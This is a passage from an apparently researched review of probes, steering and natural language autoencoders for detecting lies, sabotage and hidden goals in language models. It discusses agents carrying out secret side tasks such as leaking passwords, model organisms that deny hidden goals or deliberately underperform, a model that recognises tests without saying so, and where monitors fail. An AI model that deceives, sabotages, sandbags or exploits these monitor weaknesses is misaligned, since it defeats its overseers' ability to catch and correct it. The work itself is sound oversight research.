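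Ablating the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model was using that direction. The problem was ranking features by alignment alone, which ignores how active they are. When the researchers instead chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, ablating them flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 12.1% for 16 shared features.

A feature can also influence a model's answers without giving useful control over them. In one sample of 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The edit made the model say "False" more often without making it more honest. This evidence comes from only one model, one layer and one kind of instructed deception.

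### Detecting an error without correcting it

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues reported in April 2026 that steering failed to fix hallucinations in any of seven models with 117 million to 7 billion weights. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a trivia question wrongly, but steering along the resulting direction corrected no wrong answers at any of the six strengths they tried.

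This result is weaker than it sounds. The probes were mediocre, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and in the five largest models output confidence was a better detector. The steering acted at only one layer and one token position. More fundamentally, steering a model towards correctness can't make it name a painter it has never learned about. At most, steering could make the model answer "I don't know", and Roy and colleagues counted only correct answers as successes.

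Sadeghi and Becker did test for admissions of ignorance, by steering their three models towards "unknown" on questions about obscure facts. Steering raised the rate of such admissions by 18 to 44 percentage points when a model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, but by only 2 to 5 points when it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Steering corrected very few errors, even on questions that the model sometimes got right, and steering in a random direction corrected about as many. The direction therefore did control how often the models admitted ignorance, but not their accuracy.

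Missing knowledge is less likely to explain the editing failures in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which studies a safety-critical task. A probe on a Qwen model separated hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.982, but in its answers the model caught 65 hazards and missed 79. The best steering result corrected 19 of the 79 misses but disrupted 4 of the 65 correct detections. Steering with sparse autoencoder features corrected none, even though 3,695 features were associated with hazards. It also disrupted no correct answers, so the intervention may have been too weak, or in the wrong place, to have any effect.

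### Differences between behaviours, layers and moments

The separation between reading and steering is clearer for some behaviours than others. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Bajwa and Poesio found the usual pattern for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, but the reverse for sycophancy. The best sycophancy detector was a difference of averages taken at the last token, with an AUROC of 0.879 on unfamiliar data.

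The reversal may come from the data. The sycophantic and candid replies followed the same template and differed mainly in the final word. Averaging over the whole reply dilutes that difference, which would weaken the resulting steering vector. The researchers also never steered with the last-token direction, which had detected sycophancy best. So their result doesn't show that sycophancy is organised differently inside the model.

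Two measures of steering often disagreed. Steering readily changed how the model judged a transcript, such as whether it said the assistant in a dialogue was being deceptive. But when the model wrote its own replies to unfamiliar deception scenarios, steering changed another model's ratings of how deceptive they were by at most 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. A developer who tested only the model's judgement would overestimate how well the steering worked.

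Steering and detection can also work best at different layers. For sycophancy and high stakes, steering worked best in layers 6 to 10 of 32, while detection worked best at layers 19 and 20. This may be because the later layers contain a clearer record of something the model has already acted on. If so, a developer can read the record there, but it is too late to change the model's behavior by editing it.

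The part of a response that a probe is trained on makes a similar difference. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 8 to 32 billion weights that write out their reasoning before answering. They had the models complete the same partial reasoning many times to estimate how likely each behaviour was from that point on. Probes trained on these estimates predicted the more likely outcome with 64–91% accuracy. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already happened, were much worse at predicting it early in the reasoning.

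Kortukov and colleagues then used the predicting probes to control the models without editing anything. At each step, the model wrote several candidate sentences, and they kept the one with the best probe score. This reduced Qwen3-14B's share of sycophantic answers from 69.8% to 33.3%, with no malformed answers. A probe whose direction is useless for steering could still control a model this way. But repeatedly choosing the best-scoring sentence may also select for sentences that the probe gets wrong.

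### Choosing better features

Several studies suggest that steering often fails because researchers pick the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separated sparse autoencoder features that mainly track what is in the text from those that mainly affect what the model writes. In the Gemma 2 models, the second group steered far better, and the first group's features were fairly ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour aren't the best set for steering it, but that features pointing in much the same direction as a probe tend to steer comparably well, so a probe can be a useful guide.

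He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the broadest success, with *HeadEdit*. They compared the model's activations on good and bad answers to the same prompts and found the few directions along which the activations differed most. They then subtracted a scaled amount of the part of the final activations along those directions, just before the model turned the activations into word scores. This improved accuracy in all nine settings they tested, which covered needless refusals, needless tool calls and giving in to false claims, on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. On Qwen3-4B, needless tool calls fell from 97.8% to 52.9%, and the share of correct decisions about tools rose from 57.0% to 66.1%. Some other gains were much smaller.

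He and colleagues also tried random sets of directions. Probes became more accurate as they added directions, but editing along those directions had almost no effect on behaviour. In one test, a probe on eight random directions predicted with an AUROC of 0.711 whether a question required a tool. Information about a behaviour can evidently be spread so widely that a probe can detect some of it almost anywhere. The probe's accuracy is then very weak evidence of which directions control the behaviour.

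Steering with features may be the simplest way to test them. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a 4-billion-parameter model, and kept only features with a consistent effect. Some of these made the model drop an assigned role and speak as the default assistant. Because the researchers selected features for their effects, the study shows that such features exist but not how to recognise them in advance.

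These results rule out any general claim that readable features can't be edited. They also make a failed edit harder to interpret, because a better choice of direction, layer or strength might have worked.

### What a failed edit means for a detector

A probe can detect a feature without controlling it, just as a fuel gauge measures the fuel in a tank even though forcing its needle to "full" doesn't add any. If pushing on a probe's direction fails to stop a model from inventing capitals, that is no reason to distrust the probe. A detector that works on realistic test data can still work if an edit failed because the features were crowded, the information was redundant or the weights served several functions.

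However, a probe may not be linked to the behaviour it predicts in the way a fuel gauge is linked to the fuel level. A float in the tank moves the gauge's needle, so the level can't change for long without the reading changing too. But suppose an early computation in a model causes both the behaviour and a separate signal that later layers ignore. The probe reads the signal and predicts the behaviour very well. If further training then disrupts the signal but not the behaviour, the probe stops detecting the behaviour, even though the model behaves as badly as before.

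Experiments show that removing what a detector reads can leave the model's behavior almost unchanged, at least when researchers do the removing. Deleting information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer left its word predictions intact. When Galeone and colleagues removed the component along one of their detecting directions, Gemma's next-word prediction for Norlandia hardly changed, but a detector that read only that direction would have stopped working. The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues studied is less exposed to this problem, because removing what it reads changes many of the model's answers. The two detectors have almost the same AUROC, so AUROC doesn't reveal this difference.

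If later layers don't use a signal, it can vanish without affecting the model's behaviour, but it may also survive for a long time. Ordinary training doesn't directly push the model to remove or preserve it. The signal may drift as the weights behind it change for other reasons, or fade under weight decay, a common technique that pulls every weight towards zero unless the training data keeps it in place. The danger of losing the signal is much greater if developers train the model to produce good readings, because the model can lose it without behaving any differently.

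A signal that the model relies on offers more protection, but no guarantee. Training could move the same information somewhere else, much as Switch Transformer recovered its abilities after researchers barred it from using its specialised experts. Any detector can also fail in settings unlike its training data, whether or not the model uses the signal being read.

A company with a detector for sabotaged code can test whether the model relies on the direction the detector reads by ablating that direction in a test copy of the model. If the copy stops inserting security holes but still writes good code, the detector probably reads something that the sabotage depends on. If the sabotage continues, the model may not use the signal, may hold a second version of it, or may already have acted on it at an earlier layer. Training a new probe on the ablated model can reveal a second version, and repeating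 the ablation at earlier layers can test whether the model used the signal sooner.

The result should affect what the company monitors. A model that deliberately inserts a security hole probably has to represent where the hole goes and what it would allow an attacker to do. A detector for that information is less likely to stop working than one for an incidental difference between sabotaged and honest code. If the company can find only an incidental signal, the detector may still be worth running, but it should be retested on known sabotage after every round of training, because the model's ordinary output would not reveal that the signal had gone.

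## Building a lie detector and measuring what it catches

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe could catch at least 96% of a model's lies while flagging only 1% of ordinary answers. Researchers have compared many later lie detectors with this probe. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt it at the UK's AI Security Institute. The recipe has five steps:

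1. Pair statements of fact with an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deceive.
2. Cut off the last five words of each statement, run the model on the rest, and save the activations of the last five tokens at one layer.
3. Fit a classifier that separates the activations under the two kinds of instruction.
4. Score a new answer by averaging the classifier's output over the answer's tokens.
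5. Set the threshold so that 1% of answers to ordinary requests score above it.

The share of lies caught, or recall, depended heavily on the threshold. The released code had set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary answers, instead of each answer's average score. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, recall on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%, although the probe hadn't changed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that small changes, such as choosing a different layer, could alter recall a lot.

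### Defining a lie and labelling examples

Hollinsworth and colleagues published a more ambitious detector in October 2026. To avoid philosophical uncertainty about what counts as deception, they trained it to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believes:

- The transcript makes the truth clear. For example, a tool reports that a test failed, and the model then says that it passed.
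- The model gives the opposite answer when nothing pushes it to lie.
- The model could have done well in training only by absorbing the fact.

The researchers call a falsehood contextual if the transcript alone is enough to show that it is false. Otherwise they call it introspective, as when a model falsely denies having a hidden goal. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect because their labels hold for any model able to follow the transcript. The researchers therefore trained their probes on contextual falsehoods and tested whether the probes also detected introspective ones.

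Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts contain falsehoods. About three quarters come from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". The lie is "No" after an honest answer and "Yes" after a dishonest one, so a probe can't succeed by recognising one of the two words. Another 18% come from sources in which models lied while playing games, under instructions or pressure, or after a long run of disreputable behaviour. The researchers mixed in text that the lying model hadn't written, so that a probe couldn't rely on authorship to identify lies.

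An estimated 0.74% of the labels are wrong, based on a check with Claude Fable 5. A bigger weakness is that most of the conversations are artificial and only 5.5% include written reasoning, which today's agents produce constantly.

Labels can be much worse than this. Cooney and colleagues had an AI model recheck a published test of lying under pressure, and its judgement differed from the label on 34% of the supposed lies. They also surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to deny something may have learned only to repeat the denial. Many of these organisms were made from Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. Without any special training, it falsely reported having hidden behaviours on 17.5–20% of questions, compared with 0–2.5% for two newer Qwen models.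 A detector's score on such organisms, good or poor, may reflect bad labels.

### Choosing layers, tokens and a probe

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe, all of which read six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. The sizes below are for Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion weights.

| Probe | What it reads | How it combines the readings | Trained values |
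|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Last token | Averages six linear probes, one per layer | 24,582 |
| MLP ensemble | Last token | Averages six small neural networks, one per layer | 6.3 million |
| EFC | All tokens in the last exchange | Uses the average activations and how they vary together across tokens | 3.2 million |
| Axial | All tokens in the last exchange | Uses a small transformer that compares tokens, then layers | 7.3 million |

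On unseen examples from the training dataset, the axial and EFC probes were almost perfect, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.997, while the single-layer linear probes averaged 0.925. But this advantage didn't carry over reliably to new situations. In a test of sabotage by AI agents, with thresholds set to flag 1% of innocent steps, the EFC probe caught 64.5% of Kimi K3's bad steps and the linear ensemble caught only 16.4%. The linear ensemble did better on Nemotron-3 Ultra, a 550-billion-weight model, where it caught 45.6% compared with the EFC probe's 29.1%. A developer therefore has to compare probes on the model they intend to monitor.

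More training data helped more consistently. Going from 39,000 examples to the full training set raised every probe's AUROC on the three largest models, though often by less than 0.01. Drawing the same number of examples from more sources made little difference.

Probes can also fail on long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one test, they buried short harmful requests in huge amounts of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged its score over all the tokens missed 99% of these requests, because the average dilutes a few high scores. If 50 tokens in a million score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.0005.

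Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average solves this but causes false alarms. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, an input of a million such tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does. One probe of this kind missed 0.4% of the buried requests but flagged 7.8% of long harmless inputs, and a larger version flagged 82%. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the buried requests and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless inputs.

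Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had to solve a related problem at Anthropic, where they wanted a probe to score an answer while the model was still writing it. Their labels applied to whole conversations, but a harmful conversation often begins harmlessly. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to be unsure about openings that occur in both kinds of conversation. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens and then weighted the training error at each position:

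weight at token t = e^(z(t)) / sum of e^(z) over all positions

Here z(t) is the averaged score at token t. Positions that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe isn't penalized for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. A confident false alarm gets a lot of weight because one alarm is enough to stop the answer. The probe read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and versions that read fewer layers missed more attacks.

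### Asking the model about what it just did

A lie detector needs a statement to evaluate, but an agent that copies a password file hasn't asserted anything. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore add a question after each of the agent's steps, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and write the agent's reply themselves. If the agent has been working on a hidden task, the reply "No" is a knowing falsehood.

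They then repeat this with the reply "Yes" and subtract:

contrast score = score with "No" − score with "Yes"

Suppose the probe gives one step 0.7 with "No" and 0.2 with "Yes". The contrast is 0.5, which is suspicious. If another step gets 0.7 with "No" and 0.75 with "Yes", the contrast is −0.05, and the high scores probably come from something else in the conversation, such as its subject.

Changing the wording of the question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, which has 2 billion weights, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with at least 9 billion weights.

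### Catching sabotage by agents

The main tests used two collections of tasks for agents, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In each, an agent has an ordinary job, and in some runs its instructions also include a secret side task. For instance, one agent had to repay a user's friends after a holiday while also sending 5,000 to someone else's account. In BashArena, the agents administer computer systems, and the side tasks include disabling a firewall and leaking passwords. Another AI model identified the step where the agent began the side task. Steps from that point on counted as bad, and all others as innocent.

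On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena. The strongest monitors that read only the text of the agent's actions reached 97.7% and 97.6%. These differences look small, but AUROC hides a much larger gap in recall. For BashArena, the researchers compared the EFC probe with Claude Haiku 5.5 on the same steps, setting each threshold to flag 1% of innocent ones:

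| Agent | Probe AUROC | Haiku AUROC | Probe recall | Haiku recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980 | 0.976 | 73% | 35% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 | 0.967 | 66% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 92% | 48% |

The researchers treated steps that Haiku refused to score as maximally suspicious, which used up part of its allowance of false alarms. That can't explain the gap on Kimi K3, where Haiku refused only about 0.1% of steps. Refusals matter more on SHADE-Arena, where Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 5% of innocent steps, so no threshold could keep its false alarms to 1%. Kimi K3 refused nothing when used as a monitor, but it still caught 25 to 28 percentage points fewer of Qwen's bad steps than the EFC probe did. On SHADE-Arena, however, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of Kimi K3's bad steps, slightly more than the best probe.

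These results probably overstate how well the probes would work in real use. The researchers set each threshold on the same innocent steps they used to measure false alarms. They also chose a more specific question for BashArena, about "a hidden side task", after comparing wordings on the test transcripts. They left out 11 SHADE-Arena scenarios in which it was hard to say which steps were bad, and those may well be harder to detect. The agents were also following instructions to sabotage, and may represent instructed sabotage differently from sabotage they chose themselves. The text monitors couldn't read the agents' reasoning, so a company whose agents reason openly has a stronger alternative to probes than this test suggests.

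A false-positive rate of 1% per step can also mean a much higher rate per run. Qwen's innocent BashArena runs averaged 78 steps, so if false alarms were independent, 54% of those runs would have at least one. False alarms probably cluster, which would lower the share, but some honest jobs closely resemble sabotage. In a few dozen of the innocent runs, the agent gave a user unrestricted administrator access or cleared firewall rules.

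### Detecting hidden goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether their probes could detect introspective falsehoods. In one experiment, a model gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question all ten times it was asked, then changed its answer after seeing a hint. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion weights, the axial probe detected almost perfectly whether the final answer matched the model's original belief. In another experiment, Chinese models repeated official positions on politically sensitive questions. All four probes had AUROCs of at least 98%, except on the smallest model.

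Lies about hidden goals were harder to detect. The researchers asked eight model organisms built from Qwen3.6-27B about a goal each one had and about goals it didn't have. Each organism denied having any of them, so only its denial of the real goal was a lie. The axial probe's AUROC ranged from 90.4% to 99.7% on five organisms, but was 81% and 83% on the two that secretly assumed the user's gender and 63% on the one that deliberately got maths questions wrong.

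The researchers suspect that the maths organism doesn't believe it has the goal when someone asks about it. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 93%. This fits their explanation, but the example also puts evidence of the behaviour in the transcript, which makes the denial more like the contextual falsehoods the probe was trained on. The probe may therefore have failed in the original test for some other reason.

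A second, clearer limit is that detection can depend on how the model's instructions describe the user. The researchers built one organism to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, when the user was described as an enterprise customer. It recommended the company in 158 of 159 answers about computer chips to enterprise customers and in none to free users. When an enterprise customer asked about the goal, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When a free user asked, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users doesn't "know" about the goal. If so, the denial isn't a lie by their definition. But an auditor who asked only as a free user would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

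The probe also did no better here than a much simpler method, in which the researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This method needs no training data, yet its median AUROC across the eight organisms was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the axial probe. At a 2% false-positive rate, the two methods caught a median of 39% and 40% of lies. The probes beat this method at catching sabotage by agents, but for hidden goals, the results don't show that reading activations adds anything to reading output probabilities. A probe might hold up better if a model were trained to give confident false answers, though that would need its own test.

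### Why an earlier study found little

Seven of the eight organisms came from Cooney and colleagues, who had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in June 2026. They trained 13 organisms from two 27-billion-weight Qwen models. They took more care than most to check what the organisms believed. They asked one that secretly assumed the user was a woman to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, and it used the feminine form of the verb, although the request didn't mention gender. They also kept only lies for which the model's written reasoning showed the belief it was denying.

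They tested four detectors. The first was the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the second was a new probe that reads the activations at the model's answer to "did you lie?" The third looks for a pattern in the model's answer probabilities on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The fourth is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the transcript and the model's reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left alone, so guessing gives 0.5.

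| Detector | Balanced accuracy on lies from prompts | Balanced accuracy on trained organisms | AUROC on trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.82 on the trained organisms. This was partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

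Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion weights, all four detectors worked better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. This is encouraging, but there is no evidence yet that the trend holds for lies a model learned to tell in training.

Part of the disagreement between the two studies comes from how they measured success. Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds on ordinary requests, then applied them unchanged to questions about hidden behaviour. A detector that catches 4% of lies and flags no honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it ranks most lies above most honest answers. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so its scores partly separated lies from honest answers, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting AUROC and setting thresholds on each organism's own honest denials. This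 is a fair way to test what the activations contain, but a developer who doesn't know a model's hidden goal can't be sure which of its denials are honest.

Even by AUROC, the later study did considerably better, with a median of about 0.91. It used more varied training data, read several layers and many tokens, and subtracted the "Yes" score from the "No" score or the reverse. Comparing the model's own answer probabilities worked equally well, so much of the improvement on hidden goals may come from how the researchers put the question rather than from the larger dataset and probes. The studies also agree more than their headlines suggest, since the later probes still performed poorly on the gender and maths organisms.

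### Probes in production

The probes closest to everyday use detect misuse by people, not lies by models. This is an easier problem because an expert can usually label a harmful request by reading it. Still, these probes provide the best evidence on running costs and false alarms with real users.

Probes add little computation because the model has already produced the activations they read. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Gemma 3, an openly available model family. A linear probe that reads 4,096 values from each of the 46 layers in the 27-billion-weight version needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. Running even a separate 4-billion-weight model as a classifier takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

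Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in versions of Gemini available to users, drawing on the work by Kramár and colleagues. The probe they selected for further study cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to check each request. Its errors varied greatly with the kind of input:

| Input | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% wrongly flagged |
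| Harmless questions about cybersecurity | 6.7% wrongly flagged |
| Short attack requests | 8.6% missed |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% missed |
| Attacks rewritten by an AI model to avoid detection | 42.5% missed |

These figures partly reflect how the researchers chose to set the threshold. They gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare and blocking ordinary users is a serious drawback. A developer worried about catastrophic sabotage would probably weight them differently.

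The probe worked better when combined with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low, and otherwise sent the request to Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A combination of the two could also make fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the error rates were very uncertain.

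Anthropic's system protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check inputs and outputs. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. In the newer version, a linear probe checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

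final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues ran this on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, as a trial alongside the live system. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The full system used about a fortieth of the computing power needed to run a language-model classifier on all traffic. People paid to attack it spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

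A similar two-stage system with no probe flagged slightly less traffic, 0.036%, so the low flag rate isn't mainly due to the probe. The probe clearly cut costs eightfold compared with that system, and attackers found serious weaknesses less often. The trial can't show what share of real attacks the system with the probe caught, because nobody knows how many the traffic contained.

### When bad cases are rare

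Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 steps and 10 of them are sabotage. A probe with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 9 of the 10, but it also flags about 10,000 steps that aren't sabotage, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. Checking every alarm for five minutes would take a person more than 800 hours.

Suppose a second check examines only the flagged steps, and keeps 90% of the real catches and 1% of the false alarms. That leaves about 8 real catches and 100 false alarms, so about one alarm in 13 is real. A person could check them all in about nine hours. It's plausible that a second check could remove 99% of false alarms. In Anthropic's trial, the second stage reduced the flagged share from 5.5% to 0.05%, clearing about 99% of what the probe had passed on.

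But the second check has to achieve this on the steps that the first wrongly flagged. Suppose the company measures the second check's false-positive rate on ordinary steps and gets 1%. That rate may not hold for the 10,000 steps it will receive, because many may be legitimate firewall changes or password resets, which both checks tend to flag. If the second check wrongly flags half of them, the company has 5,000 false alarms to deal with, and if it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, all 10,000 remain.

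If the two checks instead share blind spots on real sabotage, the company might keep all 9 catches rather than 8, because the second check is never run on the one bad step that the probe missed. Shared blind spots are a drawback when the company runs both checks on every step and lets either raise the alarm, because a second check that misses the same steps as the first adds no catches.

The ten bad steps may also share a cause, such as one model using the same trick each time. The two checks in sequence still catch about 8 steps on average. But if they always catch either all ten steps or none, they have an 81% chance of catching all and a 19% chance of catching none, compared with about a one in 16 million chance of catching none if the outcomes were independent. The chance of catching none matters far more than the average to a company that needs to catch a saboteur only once.

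There is some evidence that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested both on about 7,000 attempts to get weapons information from Claude. A probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. However, these attacks came from people, and the relevant evidence was in the conversation. When a model lies about a hidden goal, the transcript may contain no evidence of the lie. In that case, a second check that reads only the transcript can't dismiss the probe's false alarms without also dismissing real detections.

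## Using read-only tools in audits before release

A detector that monitors a model in use checks for something its developers chose in advance, such as lying, and has to use little compute because it runs on everything the model does. An auditor who examines a model before release doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong with it, but can study a single strange conversation for hours, use tools that need far too much compute to run on every step, and test each suspicion with an experiment.

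Auditors who don't know what to look for can't use most probes, which need labelled examples of the problem. They therefore want tools that can reveal things they weren't looking for. Sparse autoencoders can do this, but someone has to interpret the features they find. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a tool that describes activations in ordinary English.

### Turning an activation into text and back

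The tool is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Each round of training has four steps:

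1. Run the original model on some text and save an activation h from one layer.
2. Have the verbaliser write a description z.
3. Have the reconstructor turn z into a rebuilt activation R(z), and compute the error ‖h − R(z)‖².
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour descriptions that lead to small errors.

A description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, so training should favour informative descriptions. The researchers measured progress by the fraction of variance explained:

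FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

The text produced by the evaluated NLAs captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations. A concealed intention could be in the 20–40% that the text did not capture.

The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and began by training both copies on its summaries. This training made the descriptions readable, but it also taught the verbaliser to write plausible guesses about a model's thoughts. The researchers acknowledge that this training introduced unknown biases.

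The two copies might also have developed a private code, using odd word choices to carry information that a human reader would miss. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The activations rebuilt from the altered text were only slightly less accurate, so most of the information was probably in the text's ordinary meaning.

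### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

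In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, supported this account. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

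The most important finding for safety testing was that Opus 4.6 often seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. For each transcript, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated a description for each. They counted the transcript as "aware" if a grading model judged that any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of being tested. By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives some of the rates:

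| Transcripts | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| Coding problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified | 26% |
| Tests of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved when that belief should have changed. The measure was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered the model away from it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. These checks are fairly good evidence that the NLA detects something related to awareness of testing.

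However, the percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested, and they depend partly on how many tokens the researchers sample. If one description in a thousand wrongly suggested awareness, checking 50 descriptions per transcript would flag about 5% of transcripts, and checking 500 would flag about 39%.

A test in which the model could blackmail an engineer shows how unreliable the absolute numbers are. The NLA detected awareness there less often than Opus 4.6 voiced it, and detected none even at tokens next to where the model voiced its suspicion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Opus 4.6, describes the same test with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle also read 50 random tokens per transcript, but it detected very high rates of unvoiced awareness.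 At least one of the two tools must have been badly wrong about how common awareness was.

### False details and high costs

NLA descriptions also contain fabricated claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common and that further training didn't make them rarer. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about its details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true.

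An auditor can catch an invented detail by reading the original text, but can't check a claim about the model's thoughts this way. The researchers measured accuracy only for claims about the text. They therefore advise auditors to look for repeated themes and confirm them with another method.

NLAs also take too much compute for monitoring, so they are better suited to audits. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Running a linear probe on the same transcript adds almost no compute.

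### Finding a motive that researchers planted

Model organisms can show whether a tool helps auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score AI models during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. The auditor, an AI agent, could talk to the model and use various tools. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known scoring errors.

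Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is a large relative improvement, although most audits still failed. Repeating the audit might help. If runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed about 94% of the time. But the company would then have to work out which of 20 mostly conflicting reports was right.

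The researchers also had an advantage that a real auditor might lack, because earlier work on this model had shown which layer contained features about scoring biases. They trained the NLA on that layer. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive that connected them. In another version of the test, agents could search the early training data, which contained the invented study. Searching worked well by itself, and adding an NLA didn't help.

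### A harder set of models to audit

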